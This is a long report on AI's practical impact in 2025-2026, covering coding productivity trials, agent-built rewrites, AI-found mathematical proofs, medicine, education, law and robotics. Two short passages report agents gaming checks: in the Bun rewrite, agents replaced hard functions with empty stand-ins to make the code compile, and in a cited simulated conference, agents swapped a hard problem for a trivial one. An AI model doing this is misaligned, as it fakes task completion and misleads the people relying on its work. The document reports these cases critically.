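From February to June 2025, METR tested whether AI tools saved experienced open-source developers time. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant reports that the developers had thought AI was speeding them up. The participant finds a slowdown plausible for those tasks and the models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7, but warns against drawing broader conclusions.

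METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted over 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had chosen not to submit some tasks. One developer avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

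A trial can substantially understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on eight of them and nine hours on the other two, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 74. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of 10% instead of 26%.

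METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some developers never finished the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates time savings of 5% to 25% depending on the context, though it deliberately uses some assumptions that favour AI.

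METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its second trial found. That seems right, because the missing tasks were the ones where developers expected AI to help most. Neither trial is a good guide to the agents of late 2026. It may also be too late to repeat the experiment in this form, since the developers who gain the most from AI are the least willing to do half their work without it.

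### The rewrites of Bun and GitHub's Copilot software

Programmers have long considered it a mistake to rewrite a large working program from scratch, because it takes years and users gain little. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists several companies that did so in 2026. The two best-documented cases are Bun, a program that agents translated in under two weeks, and the software that runs GitHub's Copilot agent.

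| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of the language Zig, translated into Rust | Over 800,000 lines of Rust, translated from TypeScript |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| People | One engineer | One lead engineer, with a team that reviewed the work and built connections to other software |
| Cost of AI | About $165,000 at list prices | About $120,000 |
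| Lead engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |

Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, was tired of fixing crashes caused by mistakes in handling memory. He decided to rewrite Bun from Zig into Rust, which rejects many of those mistakes before a program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he first spent three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig into Rust, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

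For each piece of code, one copy of Claude wrote the translation and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the code, so that the writer's reasoning would not persuade them to accept it. Another copy then corrected the mistakes. At the peak, 64 copies were working at once.

The new code did not compile at first. The agents worked through about 16,000 errors, then turned to Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

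Sumner watched for problems throughout. Early on, the agents kept overwriting each other's files. Later, when he asked them to make everything compile, they replaced some difficult functions with empty stand-ins. In each case he changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

The 11 days cover the work until every test passed and Sumner adopted the new code. Testing and security reviews continued for weeks, and the team found and fixed 19 new faults. One came from a safety check that looks almost the same in both languages. Rust leaves that check out of the finished program, so it also left out a necessary step that the original programmers had put inside the check.

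GitHub worked more gradually, replacing one component at a time in 128 batches while continuing to release new versions, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues did some of the building and much of the reviewing. The lead engineer, Stephen Toub, put in about three weeks of his own time.

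Jovanović also notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. People have to rely mostly on tests and on reading samples to trust code of this size, which considerably changes what it means to be responsible for a program.

Both companies have a reason to make the results sound good, since GitHub sells Copilot and Bun belongs to Anthropic. The estimates of how long people would have taken are the engineers' guesses. But the programs are in use. Claude Code has run on the new version of Bun since June, and it starts 10% faster on Linux.

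These savings don't lead directly to lost jobs. Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on the rewrite, and Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a project of this size was not affordable before agents. In both cases, AI mostly did work that nobody would otherwise have done.

### Whether agents can also build something new

Rewriting an existing program suits agents unusually well because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex argues that new products are harder because no test can determine how a screen should feel or whether a feature should exist.

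Anthropic's Scion, a new system for storing every version of the company's code, is a partial counterexample. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic’s Scion* reports that seven engineers built it and several related tools, and moved the whole company onto it, in five months. A similar project at Google took a larger team over four years, although Google's problem was harder. Scion was new software, but it was easier to check than most new products because engineers already knew what such a system has to do and could measure whether it worked.

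Anthropic needed Scion partly because of its own agents. While the team was building Scion, the amount of code the company merged each day rose tenfold, and Git, the standard tool, had trouble handling the volume. Faster coding had shifted the bottleneck to version control, which few people had worried about.

Other bottlenecks are steps that people do. In *Engineering at AI Speed*, Wolff says the Claude Code team produces 90% of its code with its own tools, and that the bottleneck has moved from writing software to deciding how to design it.

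### From AlphaFold to theorem provers

AI's first big success in research was AlphaFold, a narrow system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Working out a protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years, but AlphaFold's public database has predictions for over 200 million proteins. A biologist can look one up in minutes and move on to the next question, such as where a drug might attach. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But the system answers only one kind of question, and people have to decide what to do with the answer.

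General-purpose models can now do research in fields they weren't built specifically for. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), the newsletter Understanding AI reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. It limits the error in estimates of how many primes lie below a large number.

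Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). This problem had been open since the late 1970s and is about two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

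For larger grids, both formulas have an enormous number of terms, about 2.4 billion billion for a 20-by-20 grid. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut, so a computer can find it in roughly n³ steps for an n-by-n grid. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, since the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of n. Lance Fortnow, who studies such problems, called this the most important result of the year in computational complexity, at least "for now".

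OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October. Many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, take too long to solve exactly, so programs compute approximate answers. The best standard method for the network problem guarantees about 88% of the maximum number of links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, so a fast method for doing so would also give fast solutions to a huge range of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

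Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. This is some evidence that models can do more than recombine existing ideas, at least in mathematics.

### What the proof checker did and what people did

All three results came with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. Mathematicians normally leave out steps that other experts can fill in, but Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something it has already checked.

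The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines long. The Lean community certified it the next day, after several independent checks. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with his own computer checks.

Lean can't check whether the statement it has verified is the one mathematicians care about. A person has to read the definitions and the final statement to make sure they express the Riemann hypothesis. This is much less work than reading the proof, but skipping it would be a mistake. In the simulated conference that Genewein and colleagues describe, agents cheated by replacing a hard problem with a trivial one.

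People also contributed in other ways, to varying degrees. They chose the problems and had developed the mathematics that the models learned from. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis for much of the way, but Zvi quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". By contrast, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that some of the people who prompted agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical expertise.

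### Fifty problems in theoretical physics

Physics has had no comparable breakthrough, but AI has become very good at physics calculations. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* found that leading models failed most of its research-level problems. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra was solving nearly all of a similar but probably harder set.

Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for unpublished problems with answers that were easy to check and hard to guess. Many of the 50 they collected are variations on recent papers. For one, an agent has to redo a published calculation about a kind of black hole in four dimensions instead of five. A physicist who had worked on the original paper needed about a day. The researchers gave each agent one attempt with web search and one without.

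| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's 50 attempts with web search cost $116, or $2.33 each. Its only real failure was a puzzle that asked for the equation behind a given curve, and no other agent solved it either. The specialists looked again at several other apparent failures and found that the mistakes were in their own solutions.

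Removing web search made little difference to the models' results, even on problems that depend on formulas from particular papers, so the models have probably memorised much of the literature. The weaker models sometimes used this knowledge carelessly. In the black-hole problem, for example, Gemini and GLM applied the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them.

The test's main limit is that a physicist reaches this kind of calculation late in a project. Someone first has to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into something calculable. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues say agents are poor at changing direction like this, and that the new problems agents suggest tend to be about dull details. The researchers could not quantify these impressions and don't claim they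 will hold for future models.

Agents also complicate the training of physicists. Supervisors used to give new students problems like these as first projects. Now that an agent can solve them for a few dollars, the only benefit of assigning them to students is the practice. But that practice is presumably part of how physicists learn which questions are worth asking, a skill agents still lack.

### When results outrun understanding

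If AI makes it easy to produce papers, people have to spend more time deciding which papers deserve attention. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already had to change its rules. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them.

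STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for the 2027 conference, or perhaps many more without new limits. STOC now lists 1,665, despite a limit of five per author. Submissions grew faster at ICLR, a conference on machine learning, where they rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

Under the new rules, submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it, and STOC requires every listed author to be human. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the result. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

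The last rule helps researchers learn from each other, which is also a purpose of the conference. It may seem harsh when the theorem is correct, but the audience learns little from a speaker who can't answer questions. A proof checker doesn't solve this problem, because it can establish that a result is true without anyone understanding why.

Watching all the videos would take at least 555 hours, so reviewers aren't required to. The committee has 99 members, and if three of them read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read instead of 24. AI can help by checking proofs and searching for earlier work, but STOC still wants people to judge the papers. It calls the rules an experiment, and they may not last if models become better than people at writing, explaining and judging papers.

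In May 2026, arXiv, the main public archive for papers in physics, mathematics and computer science, announced one-year bans for authors who leave clear signs of unchecked AI text in their papers, such as a chatbot's offer to make further changes (Maruccia, 2026).

### Why laboratory science moves more slowly

An AI agent doing theoretical research can test an idea in seconds because it doesn't have to wait for a physical process such as a chemical reaction. Even long theoretical projects are quick by laboratory standards. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research from start to finish, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting averaged 1.7 hours and $27 per attempt.

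OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) describes a project that connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to find cheaper ways to make proteins without living cells. The model designed the experiments, robots carried them out, and the model used the results to plan the next round. The project tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by 40% compared with the previous best method. Beating that method took three rounds of experiments over two months, even though the AI could read the results and plan the next round far faster than a person.

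A better model would speed up research only slightly when running experiments takes up most of the time. If a round of experiments takes 20 days, including two that people spend on planning, an AI that plans instantly shortens the round by only 10%. Robots can run thousands of tests in parallel, which helps a great deal when the tests are independent, but not when each round depends on the results of the last.

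The larger savings would come from needing fewer experiments. A good enough model could choose more informative ones, or predict some results without running them, as AlphaFold does for protein shapes. AlphaFold learned to do this from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had spent decades determining in the laboratory. Few other areas of biology have data of that size and quality, and collecting it takes time. A study of how a treatment affects ageing in mice, for example, can last two or three years, because that is how long the mice live.

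## Medicine, education and law

Doctors, teachers and lawyers work largely with information, as programmers do, but they can't adopt a capable model as freely. The law reserves many tasks, such as prescribing drugs or representing someone in court, for people with a licence. A patient or client who is harmed can sue, so someone has to be liable. Many people also want a human to deliver a cancer diagnosis or teach their children.

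AI is moving through roughly the same stages in medicine, education and law. Single-task tools came first, such as software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, picks a pupil's next exercise or finds every contract with a certain clause. Language models then brought general assistants that professionals can consult about almost any part of a case. Later systems could do most of the cognitive work, leaving professionals to deal with people and take responsibility.

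### AI and breast cancer screening

The best evidence for a narrow medical tool comes from a Swedish trial of mammograms (breast X-rays). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 105,934 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. For the other half, AI software chose whether one or two radiologists should read the scan and helped them spot cancers, so at least one person still read every scan.

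| | With AI | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row matters most to patients because it covers cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to show that AI was at most 20% worse than the standard method, and it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as an established reduction, which the data don't justify. The evidence for a practical benefit is clearer, as earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

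The women joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022. The final results, which are the best medical evidence about this software, came out in January 2026, more than four years after the trial began.

### A general assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, moved from a narrow tool to a general one within about five years. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In 2019 and 2020 Penda built decision trees into its electronic records to remind staff of the guidelines for some common conditions. Together with other improvements, this raised compliance from 40% to over 90% in a year. But the decision trees could not cover the wide range of problems patients bring.

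Penda's first language-model tool, in 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The next version, AI Consult, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background and checked the notes as the clinician worked. It showed green for no concern, yellow for advice and red for a serious problem. Clinicians had to read a red warning before they could continue, but they could overrule it.

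Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had given an AI tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 doctors reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not have the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

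In the first month, clinicians who saw the tool's red warnings left almost as many problems unresolved as those who did not. Penda then coached its staff, appointed an enthusiast at each clinic and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The warnings had a larger effect after that, although the model was the same.

A more rigorous trial followed immediately, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured AI but was still compatible with no effect. Clinicians with AI did write better notes and more appropriate treatment plans.

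The result was weak partly because about 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. The tool can still matter a great deal to an individual patient. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who says it helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

Another reason is that clinicians often did not act on good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed it in only 20% of cases, and the experts judged the clinician's response unjustified in 72%. This is an argument for letting AI do more of the work. However, the experts also judged 4% of the advice unsafe or inappropriate, which is far too much for an unsupervised system. Newer models would probably reduce the 4%, but clinicians might still not follow good advice.

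### Why faster drug discovery helps patients slowly

AI can suggest a new drug in an afternoon, but someone has to find out whether it works in people. The number of patients this takes depends on how rare the outcome is and how large an effect the researchers hope to detect. For rare outcomes, a common rule of thumb is

n ≈ 16 · p / d²

where n is the number of patients in each of two groups, p is the average share of patients who have the outcome, and d is the difference between the groups. A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

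In the Kenyan trial, 0.4% of patients without AI died or went to hospital, compared with 0.3% of patients with it. Testing whether a difference that small is real would take 16 × 0.0035 / 0.001² = 56,000 patients in each group, or 112,000 in total. Agweyu and colleagues report that such a trial would need more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend theirs.

Better AI could reduce these numbers by finding more effective drugs. If p stays about the same, doubling the effect cuts the number of patients a trial needs by three-quarters. But AI doesn't make the disease progress any faster, so a trial that measures survival after five years still takes at least five years.

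If a drug takes 12 years to reach patients, with 4 for discovery, 7 for human trials and 1 for a regulator's review, AI that made discovery instant would cut the total to 8 years. The larger gain may come from choosing better candidates, because most drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from, say, one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines, though each would take just as long.

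Regulators could also speed up drug approval by accepting earlier signs of success, such as a shrinking tumour instead of longer survival, as they already do for some serious diseases. The risk is that more drugs would reach patients and then turn out not to help. AI might eventually predict which early signs can be trusted, but researchers would need years of data from completed trials to check those predictions.

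### When AI tutors help and when they do harm

Education researchers have wanted a cheap private tutor since 1984, when Benjamin Bloom reported that one-to-one tutoring raised results by two standard deviations. That would take an average pupil to about the 98th percentile. Narrow software has achieved part of that gain. In India, an after-school programme that adapted exercises to each pupil's level raised mathematics scores by 0.37 standard deviations in four and a half months, enough to move an average pupil to about the 64th percentile.

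Language models can also tutor students through conversation. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (2024), Kestin, Miller and colleagues had 194 physics students at Harvard University take one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in a well-taught class. The median score rose from 2.75 to 4.5 with the tutor and to 3.5 in class. The typical student spent 49 minutes with the tutor and 60 in class. The researchers had given the tutor worked solutions to prevent mistakes, and it led students through each problem one part at a time. They tested students right after the lesson, so the result may not reflect what students remembered later.

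*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested a free chatbot in nine Nigerian secondary schools. The schools offered pupils twelve 90-minute sessions after school, where they worked in pairs on English lessons while a teacher kept them on task. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations compared with pupils who had no sessions, and they also did better in the ordinary end-of-year exam.

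Some of that gain probably came from up to 18 hours of extra study time, which the comparison group didn't get. Also, only 64% of the pupils offered the sessions and 50% of the others took the final test. The researchers found a positive effect even under cautious assumptions about the missing pupils. They equate the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, which implies that a normal year there adds only about 0.15 standard deviations.

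The best-known warning is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a study of nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some used an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice, and others used a version that offered hints designed by teachers.

| | Grades in practice, with AI | Grades afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
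| Chatbot that gives hints | 127% higher | Harm largely removed |

Students used the ordinary chatbot to get answers, so they missed the practice. In the second row, students improved by 127% in practice but made no comparable gain once the AI was gone. Teachers who judge an AI tutor by the homework it helps produce will badly overrate it.

An ordinary chatbot doesn't always harm learning, though. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of the students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things. The gains faded for the few who had it write for them, but they chose to use it that way and may have differed from the others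 in other respects.

The harder problem may be getting pupils to use a good tutor. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Pupils who practised mathematics with Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to coach instead of giving answers, gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what the same practice website achieves without AI. The median pupil wrote to the tutor on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake.

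All these trials are small or cover only a short part of a child's schooling, and most used models that are now old. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found strong causal evidence in only 20 of 818 papers. Newer models should explain better and make fewer mistakes, but it is less clear that they will get bored pupils to think about the material, which is a large part of a teacher's job.

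### What schooling is for if AI matches most graduates

If AI can do what most graduates do, the financial case for a degree becomes much weaker. Suppose a degree costs $220,000 in fees and lost earnings and raises pay by $20,000 a year. The graduate recovers the cost after 11 years, but if AI takes over the work after 10, the graduate is left $20,000 short. Degrees that lead to a licence could keep their value for longer, because the law would still require a qualified person even when the skill was no longer scarce.

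A common argument for studying is that people need knowledge to check what AI produces. This is a good reason to study now, while models still make mistakes that an expert would notice. This argument weakens as models improve, because checking them will require fewer people, and they will need to know more than most graduates do.

Schools also do things that don't depend on the job market. They look after children while parents work, teach them to get along with others, and give them some understanding of the world they will vote in. People still learn chess and the piano even though machines play both very well. These purposes seem enough to justify schools for children, but they are a weaker argument for a 20-year-old borrowing a large sum to take a course chosen mainly for the salary it might lead to.

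Exams would have to change sooner. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* recommended that courses which test factual knowledge consider returning to supervised exams, because AI could already help with work done at home. Employers have little reason to pay graduates more for good grades if a chatbot may have done the work.

### Legal work and the training of junior lawyers

In law, AI made people faster before it made their work better. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and unevenly. Language models can also invent court cases that sound real, which is a serious problem because lawyers rely on past cases to make their arguments.

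Schwarcz and other co-authors then tested two newer kinds of tool in *AI-Powered Lawyering*: o1-preview, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, and Vincent, which first searches a library of legal sources and bases its answer on what it finds. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 law students each did six tasks, such as drafting a contract or writing to a client. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, assigned at random. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports significant gains in quality and efficiency, which the researchers called the first evidence of consistent improvements in quality.

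Another trial, in 2026, tested whether this help weakens understanding among about 100 second- and third-year law students. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI raised overall performance by nearly 60%, and that using it in the early stages did not reduce students' later grasp of the legal principles. Schwarcz thinks the tools helped them understand the law better in the first place.

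Evidence from practising lawyers is less encouraging for beginners. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. This may be because senior lawyers can see why a draft is good, while juniors just accept it. The two results are compatible, since a student can understand one problem well after using AI and still lack the skill that comes from drafting hundreds of documents.

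None of these trials measured hiring, and the national data on young workers don't isolate law. Even so, AI could weaken firms' incentive to train junior lawyers. Suppose a junior lawyer costs a firm $150,000 a year and brings in $200,000, mostly by reviewing documents. If AI does the reviewing for $5,000, the firm would recover what it spends on the junior only years later, and might not recover it at all if the junior left for a rival. Each firm would then prefer to let others do the training, and the profession could run short of experienced lawyers while it still needed them to check AI's work.

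Replacing the experienced lawyers looks further away, given that every model scored zero on the legal tasks in GDPx.

### What better AI would not change

The obstacles to AI in these sectors have different causes, and better models would remove only some of them.

| Sector | Better AI would remove | Only new rules would remove | Only new preferences would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Unsafe advice, missed diseases | The need for a licensed prescriber, required trials | The wish to hear bad news from a person |
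| Education | Wrong explanations, answers given too soon | Required teaching qualifications, compulsory attendance | Parents' wish for human teachers, pupils' reluctance to practise |
| Law | Invented cases, overlooked documents | The need for a lawyer in court | The wish for a human advocate or judge |

Better AI would make some rules easier to change, since many exist to protect people from incompetent work. The rules wouldn't change automatically, because professional bodies often help write them and the members of those bodies have a financial interest in keeping them.

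Safer AI reduces the problem of liability but cannot settle it. Suppose an AI doctor's mistakes lead to one successful claim per 10,000 consultations, a human doctor's lead to three, and each claim costs $100,000. Insurance would then cost about $10 per consultation for the AI and $30 for the human. Even the AI's $10 is 250 times the four cents per patient that running the model cost in the Kenyan trial. Before anyone can sell that insurance, the law has to establish whether the developer, the clinic or a supervising doctor pays. Insurers also have to worry that one faulty update could harm thousands of patients in a day, whereas human doctors mostly make their mistakes separately.

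The preference for a person is a weaker barrier when AI stays in the background. Patients in the Kenyan trial never saw the tool, and they were equally satisfied with or without it. The preference also matters less when no professional is available. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. For someone who would otherwise see nobody, an AI doctor can be worth using even if it is no better than a human one. Systems that do most of a professional's work may therefore spread first in places with few professionals, if governments allow it and patients can get the tests and drugs the AI recommends.

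## Physical work

Machines have generally acquired physical skills later than intellectual ones, even when people find the physical ones much easier. For example, an AI model that can pass every nursing exam still can't lift a patient out of bed. This pattern is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts like an adult, but very hard to give it the sight and movement of a one-year-old.

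Moravec's explanation was that animals have been evolving better balance and grip for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Walking feels effortless because the brain handles it unconsciously, which is also why nobody can write down exactly how to do it. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) adds a more practical reason: office work leaves behind documents that developers can train models on, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to collect.

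Some physical skills are much harder for machines than others. In the Asterisk interview, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says dancing is fairly easy for robots because it is "just physics". Picking something up without crushing it is harder because it takes exactly the right amount of force.

Most definitions of AGI leave out physical skill, so AGI could arrive while people still do most of the farming, building and care work. Those jobs would then limit how much the economy could produce.

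### Industrial robots and driverless taxis

Industrial robots mostly avoid Moravec's paradox. A typical one is an arm bolted to a factory floor, where engineers have arranged for each part to arrive in the same position. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics, reports that 5 million were in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. China installed 59% of the new robots that year.

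A driverless taxi also does only one job, but on streets that nobody has arranged for it. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The service had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

There are two good comparisons of Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. One is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and the other is by Waymo itself (2026).

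| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 220.6 million, to March 2026 |
| Crashes a person would probably report to the police | 68% fewer | – |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | – | 94% fewer |

The two analyses agree closely on injuries, which is reassuring, although both depend on mileage figures from Waymo. Crash rates are hard to compare mainly because people report only about half of all crashes, while driverless car companies have had to report even minor scrapes. IIHS judged that only 22% of the 736 driverless-car crashes it examined were serious enough for a typical driver to report. Its results also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

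The 94% figure means about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. It doesn't show how many deaths the cars prevent, because the US has only a little over one road death per 100 million miles, and 220 million miles is too few for a firm comparison. The cities in Waymo's analysis also get no significant snow. Service in Denver, which does get snow, opened to the public only in September.

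Despite this safety record, driverless taxis have spread slowly. Lee says that Waymo's software already handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. The service is now growing and provided about 357,000 rides a week in California in September. But Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

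### Humanoid robots in factories, warehouses and homes

The third kind of machine is a robot that is run by a general-purpose model and could in principle do many jobs in places designed for people. Developers often give these robots a roughly human shape, though some have wheels instead of legs. A human shape doesn't make a robot general, and most humanoids at work today do one or two simple tasks.

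Humanoid robots are still rare. About 7,000 were sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Many went to research institutions or to companies collecting training data. Most factory deployments are still tests, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026). Public demonstrations can give a different impression, such as the record-setting performance by 151 humanoids in Shenzhen that the article describes.

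| Place | Work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| BMW, South Carolina | Figure 02 loaded parts for welding for 11 months; Figure 03 now sorts parts | Trial |
| Toyota, Canada | Seven Digit robots carry bins of parts | Leased after a year-long trial |
| GXO warehouse, Georgia | Digit robots have moved over 100,000 containers | Commercial contract since 2024 |
| ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings | 15 Kuavo robots load and move parts | Routine production |
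| Private homes | 1X's NEO does basic chores, with remote help | On sale, with production under way |

Semafor's *Toyota deploys Agility humanoids at Canadian plant* describes the Toyota lease and calls it one of the first cases of paid production work. ekriti.gr's *Αυτό το ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ έχει ήδη μετακινήσει 100.000 κιβώτια* gives the warehouse figures. GXO plans to use the robots at two more American warehouses from early 2027.

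City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that the robots at the Chinese factory handled over 60,000 parts in a year, with a success rate above 98%. They take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part. A skilled worker takes about 15, and could therefore load 60,000 parts in 250 hours, or just over six working weeks. At a 98% success rate, a robot would fail about twice in every hour of loading, so someone has to stay nearby.

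A fixed arm can load a part in as little as 10 seconds, but it can't adapt directly when the tools change, so humanoids make more sense for smaller firms that often switch products.

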